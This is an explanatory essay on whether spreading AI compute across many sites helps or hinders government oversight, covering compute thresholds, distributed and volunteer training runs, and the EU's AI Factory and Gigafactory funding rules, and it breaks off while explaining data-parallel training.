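# Does spreading AI compute across many regional sites help or hinder oversight?

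## What spreading compute can mean, and what oversight has to do

Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, or the amount of calculation those chips carry out. Its owners can gather it in a few giant sites or spread it over many smaller ones, and both are happening. The largest American sites now have enough power capacity to supply a city the size of San Diego, while the European Union puts public money into AI sites in many of its member states. The choice usually depends on electricity, land, cost and regional politics, but it also matters to public authorities that want to know where powerful models come from, check what the chips are doing, and halt a training run that looks dangerous.

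Having fewer sites gives overseers fewer places to inspect. Spreading sites across more governments gives more authorities a site they can inspect themselves, though each site may hold less computing power. People disagree about which is better partly because they use "distributed" to describe arrangements that have very little in common.

### Chips, sites and training runs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chip" only for high-end data-centre chips aimed at AI work, which excludes the graphics cards in gaming computers. Volunteers do train models on gaming hardware, so this definition misses some relevant compute. AI chips are usually measured against Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single H100, so a newer, faster chip counts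 as more than one.

A cluster is a set of chips that work as a single system. Sastry and colleagues count the chips as one cluster even when they are far apart, though developers normally keep them in one data centre because long-distance communication wastes time. A site is a place. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest sites through satellite images and building permits, treats several buildings as one data centre when they lie close together (under about 10 km, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. Its definition doesn't require the buildings to share a network. A site may therefore hold several clusters, or only part of one.

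A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which are set during a training run. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips work through a batch of data, make a small improvement to the weights, pass that update to one another and go on to the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the number of updates at about 235,000 for DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion weights. Passing the updates between chips is called synchronisation. Distance slows training at this step because chips on a slow link sit idle while they wait for the others.

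Four quantities give the size of a training run:

$$C = N \times P \times U \times T$$

N is the number of chips, P the peak number of operations each can perform per second, U the share of that peak the chips actually reach, and T the length of the run in seconds. The result, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP, whereas FLOP per second measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

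Take Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed it as the largest known AI data centre, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) imply a peak of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each of those, at 8-bit precision (short, rough numbers that chips can process quickly). Suppose the chips reach 30% of their peak, which is what Epoch AI assumes for a frontier site, and suppose one run occupies the whole site for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then

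$$C \approx (1.475 \times 10^{6}) \times (1.98 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.30 \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \approx 7.6 \times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is a ceiling for the site over 100 days. It does not describe any particular run, and several companies share the building.

The formula does not include location. A hundred sites with 14,750 H100-equivalents each would give the same C, provided U did not fall. Distance affects C only by making chips wait, which lowers U, and a large technical literature covers how far engineers can prevent this. Running half the chips for twice as long also gives the same C. An authority that looks only for big buildings can observe N at one site but has to guess the rest.

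### Why regulators became interested in chips

The underlying worry is that a model will have a dangerous capability, meaning it can do something that could cause severe harm. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, gave examples that are still useful. They include making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and enabling powerful offensive cyber operations.

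A government could try to control the other ingredients of such a model, but data, algorithms and finished weights are files, and files copy easily. Chips are objects. On that contrast Sastry and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities and institutes, built the case for governing AI through compute. (They credit Tim Hwang with an earlier outline, from 2018.) They listed four properties:

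- Compute is detectable. Large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- It is excludable. A supplier or a state can keep chips out of somebody's hands, which is much harder to do with a file.
- It is quantifiable. People can measure an amount of it, report it and verify the report.
- Few suppliers make it. A small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the circuits.

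These properties depend on geography to very different degrees. The same few firms supply the chips whether they go to one site or ten. A chip also stays excludable wherever it is, as long as somebody knows who has it. Total quantity is harder to track across sites, since ten operators can each report an accurate number without anyone adding the numbers up. Spreading compute affects detectability most, because detectability depends on thousands of chips and their power supply being in the same place.

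*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if training across distant sites keeps scaling, frontier runs (those that produce the most capable models of their time) could become harder to detect physically within a decade. It also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would therefore require total control of all distributed computing infrastructure. That seems too strong for the present, because outsiders can follow the construction of a site like Colossus 2 by satellite, which makes it easier to govern than a rack of office servers. Mueller's description fits small sites much better, and it is unclear how far it will come to apply to larger ones.

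Because compute is quantifiable, legislators can set a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute or a size of cluster above which legal duties apply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends such thresholds only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before it starts, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. But a threshold can't identify a dangerous capability. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, while particular skills sometimes improve suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 had close to no arithmetic ability, and performance then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Algorithms also improve, which the article cites estimates as equating to a doubling of training compute about every nine months, so a model of a given ability eventually takes less compute to train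 than a fixed threshold.

Lawmakers also choose which compute counts toward the total. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final main run, whereas the EU's AI Act counts all compute used to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have counted as a new model. At the rate in the example above, the whole of Colossus 2 would reach that threshold in about nine and a half hours.

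### Knowing, checking, stopping

To oversee AI compute, an authority has to know that the compute exists, check what it is being used for, and be able to stop any use the authority forbids.

Sastry and colleagues divide the subject differently, into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Allocation means steering who gets compute and for what, which is closer to industrial policy than to oversight. Their visibility category covers both knowing and checking, which are worth separating because an authority can do one well and the other badly.

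An outsider can correctly identify a data center and estimate its power use but still be wrong about its compute by nearly half. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records that on 6 November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site at Wuhu, in China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because its researchers had changed their view of which chips were inside. The power estimate hardly moved, from 199 to 197 megawatts (MW).

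An authority that knows about a data centre must still check what it is used for. The data centre may be training a new model or answering customers' questions with an existing one, and the two look much the same from outside. Power readings may distinguish them, because the chips in a training run work in sync. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a modest meter could pick out most training runs without the operator's help. The method requires a meter on the cluster, so the authority must already know that the cluster exists.

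To stop computation at a site, an authority needs a person or company that will obey its order, or a switch that an official can reach. An authority may know all about a site but have no power over it, as with a government and the data centres in neighbouring countries.

### Four things that can spread

"Distributing" compute can mean spreading it across locations, owners or jurisdictions, or dividing up a single training run. Each can be done without the others, and each makes a different oversight task harder.

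Spreading compute across locations mostly affects whether overseers know where it is. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) acknowledges that sites under 100 MW are harder to find and may together use a significant amount of power.

Spreading ownership increases the number of people an authority has to question. Even a single site's owner, operator and user may be three different companies. Epoch AI lists owner and user separately, and the two often differ. For example, Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI uses them. These arrangements can also change quickly. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1, its older Memphis site, to its other data centres, and rented it to Anthropic, a competitor, for $1.25 billion a month.

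The number of jurisdictions matters mainly for shutting sites down. A government with ten sites in its territory can act on all of them through one set of inspectors and courts, but if those sites were spread across ten countries, each government could shut down only one.

Spreading a single training run across sites is the least visible kind of spreading, because it requires no new sites. Two existing sites exchange updates over a cable, so the size of either one no longer limits the size of the model. It is also the hardest kind to check, because an inspector at one site sees only part of the work.

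### Distributed and decentralised training

Most of the technical writing concerns that last kind of spreading, and its terms are inconsistent. Engineers used "distributed training" for any run on more than one chip, a definition that now covers every frontier model. Epoch AI's 2025 article uses "decentralized" both for a company that links its own gigawatt campuses and for strangers who pool computers over the internet. Transformer uses the same word for a company that splits a run over several counties or states.

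Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, proposed a cleaner division. In their terms, distributed training runs across physically distant pools of compute while one central entity coordinates it. Decentralised training uses compute that a community contributes, and has no central coordinator. They illustrate this with a two-by-two figure that sorts training runs by the number of parties who contribute compute and the number of places where it stands:

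| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised: Grok 3 | Distributed: GPT-4.5 |
| Many parties | Multi-party centralised: "?" | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1 |

xAI trained Grok 3 on its own chips in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and the distance between them is unknown. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on chips from many contributors on different continents. The question mark means there is no known example of many parties bringing their chips to one building.

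The division is an improvement because it separates two kinds of long-distance training that use the same techniques but differ for oversight. If one company coordinates the training, officials can contact it, but if nobody does, there may be nobody to contact. "Multi-site training" is a plainer name for the coordinated kind, and it avoids confusion with the older meaning of "distributed".

But the figure doesn't quite match the definitions, because it counts contributors, while the definitions depend on whether a coordinator exists. INTELLECT-1 had many contributors, but it also had a list of approved participants, so someone controlled who could join. Kryś and colleagues say that no training protocol has yet become fully decentralised, and their conference slides mark the absence of a coordinator as "to be achieved". By their own definition, the decentralised box is also empty so far, and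 INTELLECT-1 belongs somewhere on the border.

The grid also covers only training runs. It has no axis for jurisdiction and no category for sites that never work together. Both gaps matter a good deal in Europe.

### Five arrangements, five problems

Colossus 2 is one site with one owner, but its use is spread across three companies: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding firm Cursor. The site is easy to find, and it is clear who would receive an order to stop. Epoch AI put its power at 946 MW from August until early November 2026, and at 1,246 MW by the end of November. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the real figure behind the later estimate is probably between 900 and 1,700 MW, and no plausible error would hide the site. The difficulty is telling one company's work from another's. A power meter for the whole site measures only their combined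 use, and cutting the power would halt all their work, including whatever was harmless.

The site is also not entirely in one jurisdiction. To power it quickly, the company put gas turbines just over the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, Epoch AI suggests. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reports that Musk has announced two more facilities for the project in Southaven, on the Mississippi side. This hardly matters for federal oversight, but it puts part of the world's largest site outside any single state regulator's authority.

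Microsoft's Fairwater network is distributed in the sense Kryś and colleagues intended. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes data centres joined by dedicated fibre-optic cable, "a network of sites supporting that one job", and attributes the distance between them to the shortage of land and power in any one place. The sites are roughly 700 miles apart, with five states in between, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Both are enormous and easy to find. Epoch AI puts Atlanta at 769,000 H100-equivalents and had Wisconsin at about 450,000 in the spring of 2026. A rule that applied only to single sites above one million H100-equivalents would cover neither, even though they total about 1.2 million and Microsoft built them to act as one machine. A rule written for clusters, in Sastry and colleagues' sense of the word, would cover them. The authority therefore has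 to know about the cable as well as the buildings, and count the sites' compute together. It is then in a fairly strong position, because there is one company to question and one national government over every site. Epoch AI counts compute of this sort as easy to track.

Linked sites can also fall under different governments. Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton are bidding to build an AI Gigafactory, a large, industry-led computing facility, as a group of sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). *“北方AI超级工厂”，要来了* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes a plan in which Nokia would link the sites, Nscale and Verda would supply the computing, Telia would contribute network operation, and customers would see a single service. If a customer ever trained one model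 across all four sites, the project could resemble a smaller Fairwater on Kryś and colleagues' grid. But authority over the sites would be divided, so no single national inspector could visit them all. The five firms would also each hold a different piece of the evidence, with the network records at one company and the chips at others. The EU's joint supercomputing body and the participating states will buy access time from the consortia that build and operate the facilities, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). As customers, these public bodies would learn only what their contracts entitle them to learn.

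The AI Factories, an earlier and smaller EU programme of publicly backed supercomputing sites, are spread over many countries, but they are not distributed in the technical sense because each works alone. On the grid, each would be a separate entry in the "centralised" box. Authorities know where the sites are because they helped pay for them, and each host state can inspect a site within its own borders. The sites are also small by frontier standards. CEPS's *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (2025) gives a maximum of 25,000 advanced chips each. If those were all H100s, Colossus 2 would be 59 times as large. If they were Nvidia's newer B300s, each of which counts as about two and a half H100s in Epoch AI's data, it would be about 23 times as large.

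Even a site that is small by that standard can do a lot of computation. Running 25,000 H100s for 100 days, again at 30% of peak, would take about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than four times the threshold in the Californian bill. A shared public facility is unlikely to give one customer every chip for that long, so the more realistic worry is a customer who uses part of several facilities. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transactions to avoid anti-money-laundering reporting rules. A developer divides one run among different providers so that each portion stays below a threshold. Every operator could then be truthful and still have nothing to report. They write that catching this will be challenging unless providers share information. For the AI Factories, information is easy to get, but checking for split runs depends on whether offices in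 different countries share it.

Training by volunteers over the internet reverses almost all of this, because there may be no real site. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a run open to anyone that produced Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, in 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards. Each machine held only a portion of the model, so no participant ever had all the weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights from another run that was nominally open to anyone. The organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips that a supplier could in principle trace.

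Satellite images could not have revealed these training runs, but the runs were also tiny. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per weight for each token of training data (a token is a word or part of a word). For INTELLECT-1, this gives 6 × 10²² FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. For Covenant-72B, which was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, it gives about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. At the rate assumed earlier, all of Colossus 2 could do that much computation in nine minutes. Epoch AI wrote in December 2025 that many proposals for regulating AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier, and for now it does.

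Such a run is designed to continue when machines drop out, so removing any one contributor would not stop it. But both runs had some central control. In Covenant-72B, a validator scored the contributions and chose which ones entered the model in each round. Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity owns or orchestrates their cluster, but one component, the Authorizer, admitted every machine, and their company, Pluralis Research, hosted the services that saved and monitored the run. An official could therefore have approached Pluralis to stop it. Closing the Authorizer would probably not have stopped training at once, but the run logged 669 joins and 607 departures in 40 days, and without new machines it would have ended as the existing ones left. Developers in this field want to do without such gatekeepers. If they succeed, volunteer training will have what Kryś and colleagues call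 a "no off-switch" problem, and an order to stop would have to reach every contributor separately, in every country where they were located.

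## How EU funding divides computing sites among member states

A publicly funded AI site in the European Union has a known address, a known operator and at least one government that has agreed to help pay for it, whereas a volunteer training run may have no site and no government support. The funding rules also affect how many sites the EU gets, how big they are and which countries host them.

### Who pays, and who has to agree

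The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body in Luxembourg through which the EU and participating states jointly buy supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) lists about €4.1 billion from three EU programmes, which national governments match. If the EU puts €100 million into a machine, one or more states must contribute another €100 million.

For AI Gigafactories, Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150 added conditions about timing and place. It took effect on 20 January 2026, and EuroHPC JU explained the procedure in answers to questions from member states:

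1. Before the call for bids opens, a member state commits itself to financing its share of any gigafactory built on its territory.
2. EuroHPC and the states that have made commitments sign a joint procurement agreement, and consortia of companies then bid.
3. Independent experts and a financial institution evaluate the bids, and EuroHPC's governing board selects the winners.
4. Each state that hosts a winner pays its share. A state without a winner owes nothing.

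A government that makes this commitment can't reserve the money for a favoured company, exclude projects that cross its borders, or choose the town. The EU limits state aid, meaning support that a government chooses to give to particular firms. If states picked the winners, the money would look like state aid, so EuroHPC JU gives them no role in the evaluation. However, the 38 participating states sit on the governing board that approves the result, along with the European Commission and three private members.

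A member state has to pay only for the site on its own territory, even if that site belongs to a project in several countries. It may also help finance a site abroad or buy computing time there, but nobody can require it to. A state that commits no money takes no part in the joint purchase.

### Nineteen AI Factories in sixteen countries

EuroHPC was matching EU money with national money long before the gigafactories, and by mid-2026 this approach had produced 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion. EuroHPC also supports 13 smaller outposts, the AI Factory Antennas, which help start-ups and smaller firms use AI.

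The sites differ greatly in size. EuroHPC estimates that JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, has around 24,000 H100-equivalents, while Luxembourg's MeluXina-AI is planned to have at least 2,100 chips. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, cites an estimate of about 57,000 high-end chips across the first 13 factories. That figure either is too low or leaves out older chips, since four of the sites in CEPS's table add up to about 58,000.

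In its November 2025 study, CEPS assessed whether those 13 factories were in sensible places. It gave each European region three scores from 0 to 100, for AI research papers, AI patents and venture capital in AI start-ups, and added them together. Inner London, Stockholm and the Paris, Munich and Eindhoven regions were among the leaders. Only three of the 13 factories were in a top-20 region: the French one near Paris and the German ones at Stuttgart and Jülich. Bulgaria, Greece and Slovenia each host a factory but have no leading AI region.

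Almost any policy that spread sites across countries would produce a small overlap, because five of the top 15 regions are in Germany and the highest-scoring one is outside the EU. The index also uses totals, so it favours large regions over small ones that do a lot of AI work for their size. Even so, three out of 13 is low enough to show that nobody chose sites mainly for the local AI industry.

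A second index, for computing, fitted the map better. It combines the computing power of a region's existing AI clusters with their energy efficiency, and it produced five more matches: the factories in Catalonia, northern Italy, western Poland, northern Finland and the Swedish region around Linköping. This result is partly circular, because nine of the 13 factories are at centres that already had a EuroHPC supercomputer, and a region with a supercomputer scores well for computing.

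CEPS also looked at whether the factory regions work together. For each pair of regions it compared the number of joint AI patents with the number to be expected from the regions' size and connections:

$$\text{collaboration} = \frac{\text{actual joint patents}}{\text{expected joint patents}} - 1$$

A pair that produces as many joint patents as expected scores 0, and a pair with none scores −1. Most pairs of factory regions scored −1. Vienna and the Linköping region had a strong link, but the Italian, Polish and Slovenian regions had no joint patents with any of the others. The leading AI regions scored higher, though they also collaborated mostly within their own countries.

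Patents from 2021 to 2024 are indirect evidence of how much the sites cooperate. Supercomputing centres are mostly public research bodies, which may cooperate without patenting anything, and the AI Factories did not exist at the time. CEPS's technical evidence is more persuasive. Finland's LUMI runs on AMD's chips and software, so a developer who builds a model there would have trouble moving the code to a centre with Nvidia chips. EuroHPC has hired a group led by CSC, the Finnish centre that runs LUMI, to build a single portal where users could find and request computing time at any site. CEPS expects that project to be difficult, and until the portal works, the AI Factories are linked mainly by their shared funder.

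CEPS argued that AI gigafactories should be more geographically concentrated than AI factories. Because gigafactories will need far more electricity, it proposed putting them in dedicated zones chosen for energy efficiency, with new renewable supply built for them. It added that innovation tends to cluster more tightly as a technology becomes more complex. This second argument is weaker, because CEPS itself observes that researchers can use the machines remotely and that American companies build data centres far from their engineers.

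### From five gigafactories to seven

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the gigafactories in February 2025. The plan was for three to five sites, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, and draft slides from EuroHPC JU that year had the same minimum. EuroHPC JU then asked companies for non-binding expressions of interest. The Commission counts 77 proposals (CEPS counts 76) for 60 sites in 16 member states.

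The formal call on 30 July 2026 was for up to seven gigafactories, which EuroHPC JU expects to be in at least seven member states. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* lists eighteen governments that had signed the joint procurement agreement, and the Netherlands is not among them. Eindhoven's region is one of the strongest in CEPS's ranking, but it can't have an EU-backed gigafactory unless the Dutch government commits money.

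EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the call into two lots, one for medium-sized projects and one for large ones:

| | Medium (Lot 1) | Large (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects sought | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
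| Minimum power for computing, second phase | 120 MW | 150 MW |

The chip numbers are H100-equivalents. EuroHPC calculates these with its own method, combining a chip's sustained speed in several number formats with its memory bandwidth, so comparisons with Epoch AI's figures are approximate. The first-phase minimum for a medium gigafactory is about the size of JUPITER, so a site could open as another large AI Factory and grow into a gigafactory later if the second phase is funded.

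The EU has firmly committed only the first-phase amounts, €1 billion across all seven projects. Another €4 billion or so depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Press reports put the programme at €30 billion because they add matching money from the member states and more than €20 billion that the Commission hopes private investors will provide. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only €1 billion of the headline figure is committed and that the chips will still be American.

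The EU and the states will buy their computing time over five years, under contracts that also give them some say in how the operators run the sites. EuroHPC limits its purchases in two ways. If K is what a consortium spends on computing equipment, leaving out the building, and L is the fixed limit for the lot, the EU's contribution E is at most

$$E = \min(L,\ 0.17 \times K)$$

In the first phase, EU funding reaches its fixed limit once a medium project spends about €590 million on equipment, or a large one about €1.18 billion. A consortium can buy more chips after that, since the tender sets no maximum size, but it gets no more EU money for them.

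### Waiting for bids

The deadline for both lots was originally 12 November 2026, but three weeks before that date the Commission moved it to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had come in when the deadline was extended. That is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit large bids in the last few days.

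On 5 November EuroHPC set separate deadlines for the two lots. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gave medium projects until 4 February 2027, so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments. Large projects still had to meet the December deadline. EuroHPC also announced that, for technical reasons, it would disregard everything already in the submission system, so anyone who had started a bid had to enter it again.

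At the end of the month, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported that the December deadline had also been extended, to 30 December, to give bidders for large projects more time to prepare. It cited sources who had spoken to the news agency Europa Press. One of the bidders is a Spanish consortium of the national government, the Catalan government, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the software company Multiverse Computing. No consortium was publicly known to have filed a bid by 5 December. The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027.

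The two lots were thus delayed for different reasons, one because governments needed time and the other because companies did. The regulation requires states to commit before the call opens, but EuroHPC had relaxed this by June 2026, when it told bidders that national pledges would be indicative at the launch and binding six weeks before the deadline. The annex meant to list the pledges was still empty in the version of the tender specifications dated 28 July. If the six-week rule holds, the pledges for medium projects will become binding around 24 December.

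### One gigafactory in four countries

A gigafactory can span several sites. AI Gigafactory Northern, the bid by Nokia and four other companies, would put sites at Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a location in Sweden. All four governments have signed the procurement agreement. Agence Europe lists Finland among the states taking part in the medium lot, and each state supports only one lot, so the consortium's deadline is probably in February.

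Under the tender rules, a gigafactory spread across several countries may have one site in each. The sites must share a management and business model and work as one technical system over very fast fibre. At least one must reach 75,000 chips in the second phase. The rest can be much smaller if they provide something essential to the main site, such as backup, workload sharing or specialised machines. EuroHPC also calls these smaller sites antennas, but they are computing sites within a gigafactory and have a different purpose from the AI Factory Antennas.

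A project in four countries gets no more EU money than a project in one. The four sites share the money in proportion to their chips, but if more than one reaches full gigafactory size, the full-size sites get equal shares. Suppose the largest of the Northern sites opened with 25,000 chips and the other three with 5,000 each. If the project qualified for the full €100 million, the EU would spend €62.5 million at the largest site and €12.5 million at each of the others. Each host government would have to match only the amount for its own site, so a small country could join a project that may cost billions by contributing €12.5 million.

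EuroHPC's scoring both rewards and discourages this design. EuroHPC assesses the project as a whole, and a bid can earn a high impact score by showing that it strengthens many national or regional AI communities. But the score for scale counts only sites that have reached gigafactory size. In EuroHPC's example, a project with sites of 100,000, 150,000 and 20,000 chips would get credit for 250,000. If Northern had one full-size site and three small ones, the small ones would help its impact score but add nothing to its score for scale.

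### Did national politics make the sites smaller?

Even the large gigafactories could open with 40,000 chips, when Colossus 2 already has the equivalent of 1.475 million. A political explanation is that EU money needs the consent of national governments, that governments pay for sites at home, and that the budget therefore ends up in pieces too small for a large site. (People often call this regional politics, but EuroHPC deals with national governments and leaves it to them to settle any split with their own regions.)

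National consent matters. A gigafactory can't get EU support in a country whose government has made no commitment, and EuroHPC postponed a deadline by two months because some governments had not finished their budgets.

States also mostly pay for sites at home, though they have sometimes shared a machine abroad. Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland are all partners in the LUMI AI Factory in Finland, but Poland also has an AI Factory of its own. The tender allows two states to split the matching money for one project, for example €120 million from one and €80 million from the other. No rule stops governments from pooling everything in one place, but they have little reason to, because a state that pays for a foreign site gets computing time while the host gets the site.

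EuroHPC's treatment of second sites is the best evidence that borders shape the plan. If a consortium builds two sites, the EU can buy time at both when they are in different countries, but buys time only at the larger one when they are in the same country. This favours spreading sites across countries over spreading them within one. Distance can't explain the rule, because two sites in one large country may be much farther apart than Iru and Valmiera.

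It is harder to say whether all this made the sites smaller, but a rough calculation helps. The seven projects must have at least 220,000 chips between them in the first phase. If the EU had put them all in one place, that site would be 5.5 times as large as the 40,000-chip minimum for a large project, and Colossus 2 would be 6.7 times as large as the combined site. Multiplying these two factors gives the full 37-fold gap between Colossus 2 and a large gigafactory at its opening. In multiplicative terms, dividing the budget accounts for a bit less than half of the gap, and the size of the whole programme accounts for the rest.

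These are minimums, and bidders may build more. The calculation also assumes that the money would still be available if it all went to one country. Half of the public money comes from national governments, which offered it for sites on their own territory. If EuroHPC had asked 17 of the 18 countries to pay for a gigafactory in the eighteenth, some would probably have refused.

Between 2025 and 2026, the smallest permitted gigafactory went from 100,000 chips to 75,000, but the number of sites rose from five to seven, so the combined minimum increased. Five sites at the old minimum would have had 500,000 chips, and seven at the new minimums would have 600,000 by the end of the second phase. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* links the larger number of sites to companies' strong interest in 2025. Companies had proposed sites in 16 countries before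 Regulation 2026/150, although many of them must have expected to need their government's support.

The first-phase minimums are low partly because the EU had €1 billion left for gigafactories in its current budget and could promise nothing definite from the next one. It therefore asked for a small start and a later expansion. A single national government with the same budget calendar might have done the same.

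Electricity is a less convincing explanation for the scattering of the AI Factories. CEPS treats the scattering as a sign of how hard it is to secure enough power, and observes that the Commission seems to prefer places with efficient infrastructure. But its computing index measures efficiency as operations per watt, which depends largely on how modern a cluster's chips are and doesn't measure the local grid. When CEPS compared electricity prices, only the Swedish and, to some extent, the Finnish factories came close to the American and Chinese sites. A plan based on cheap power would have put several sites in the Nordic countries and probably none in Greece or Bulgaria. Power can still limit the size of a particular site, but the second-phase minimum of 120 MW is only about a tenth of what Colossus 2 had in late November 2026, and CEPS's own remedy for scarce power is fewer, better-chosen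 locations.

Existing supercomputing centres explain very well where most AI Factories are located. They already had buildings, staff and power connections, so upgrading them was the quick option. This is compatible with the political explanation, because EuroHPC had also funded those earlier supercomputers with matched national money, and the current locations therefore partly reflect which governments had paid for one before.

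Weak private demand is the most serious rival explanation. EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion, and public money can cover only about a third of the cost of the computing equipment. Private investors must provide the rest, and they will build a large site only if they expect enough paying customers to fill it. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes public purchases as guaranteed demand, and EuroHPC wants the state to be an "anchor customer" that makes the investment less risky. Investors would need less of this help if European companies had strong demand for computing power.

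Private projects in Europe are a useful comparison because they don't depend on EuroHPC's rules. In June 2025 Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced an industrial AI cloud in Germany with about 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in its first phase. If each is worth about two and a half H100s, as the B300 is in Epoch AI's data, that makes about 25,000 H100-equivalents, the minimum for a medium gigafactory. Nvidia has also arranged projects with telecoms companies in France, Italy, Switzerland, Spain and Norway. So private investors in Europe have also planned modest sites in many countries. Politics could still be a factor, since part of what Nvidia sells is "sovereign AI", which appeals to governments and companies that want computing in their own country.

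The tender lets a consortium exceed the minimum by any amount, so if several bids come in far above 100,000 chips, that would suggest EuroHPC's division of the money wasn't holding private investors back. Bids close to the minimum would be consistent with either weak demand or the fixed limits on EU money. For now, the need for national consent explains the sites' spread across many countries much better than their small size.

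### The case for spreading the sites

EuroHPC presents spreading sites across member states as a benefit. CEPS is critical but accepts that the spread may be justified as a way to give all Europeans a chance to use the machines.

Researchers don't need a nearby machine to get computing time. Someone in Lisbon can send a job to Finland, and states that don't host a gigafactory will be able to buy time at one elsewhere. EuroHPC lets each government manage the share it has bought, so a country that contributes has hours to give to its own universities and companies. The country could get those hours from a single giant site abroad, but its parliament may be more willing to approve the money for them if the site is at home.

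The evidence on regional development is thin. CEPS counted job advertisements that asked for advanced AI skills in 2023 and 2024, and in six countries the region with the most also hosts the AI Factory. Only the Paris region and Catalonia had many such jobs by European standards. CEPS worries that the other factories will remain national hubs that attract mostly national talent, or that they will train specialists for whom there is little local work. Most of the factories were not yet running when the data were collected, so the data describe the regions the EU chose and can't show how a factory affects a region. The United States has managed with its engineers clustered around San Francisco, Seattle and New York and many of its machines in Texas, Iowa and northern Virginia.

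The third argument is resilience, which EuroHPC's rules support by allowing a small site to join a gigafactory as its backup. This works only if the sites can take over each other's jobs. The gigafactory rules require common management and fast connections from the start. The AI Factories, which use different chips and software, still lack both.

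## Whether scattered sites can train a frontier model

With common management and fast connections, European sites could share a single training run as well as cover for each other. The size of any one site would then no longer limit the size of the model. Whether this is realistic depends on how much data the sites would have to exchange and how much combined computing power they have.

### How several sites train one model

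The simplest way to divide a run is data parallelism, in which every site holds the whole model but works on different data:

1. Each site starts with an identical copy of the weights.
2. The developer divides the next batch of training data among the sites, giving more to those with more chips.
3. Each site processes its share and works out how to change every weight to reduce the model's errors. These proposed changes are called gradients.
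4. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Every site applies the same average to its own copy. The copies are still identical, and the next batch can begin.

Apart from rounding, the result is what one large site would have produced. Distance costs time, but it doesn't make the model worse.

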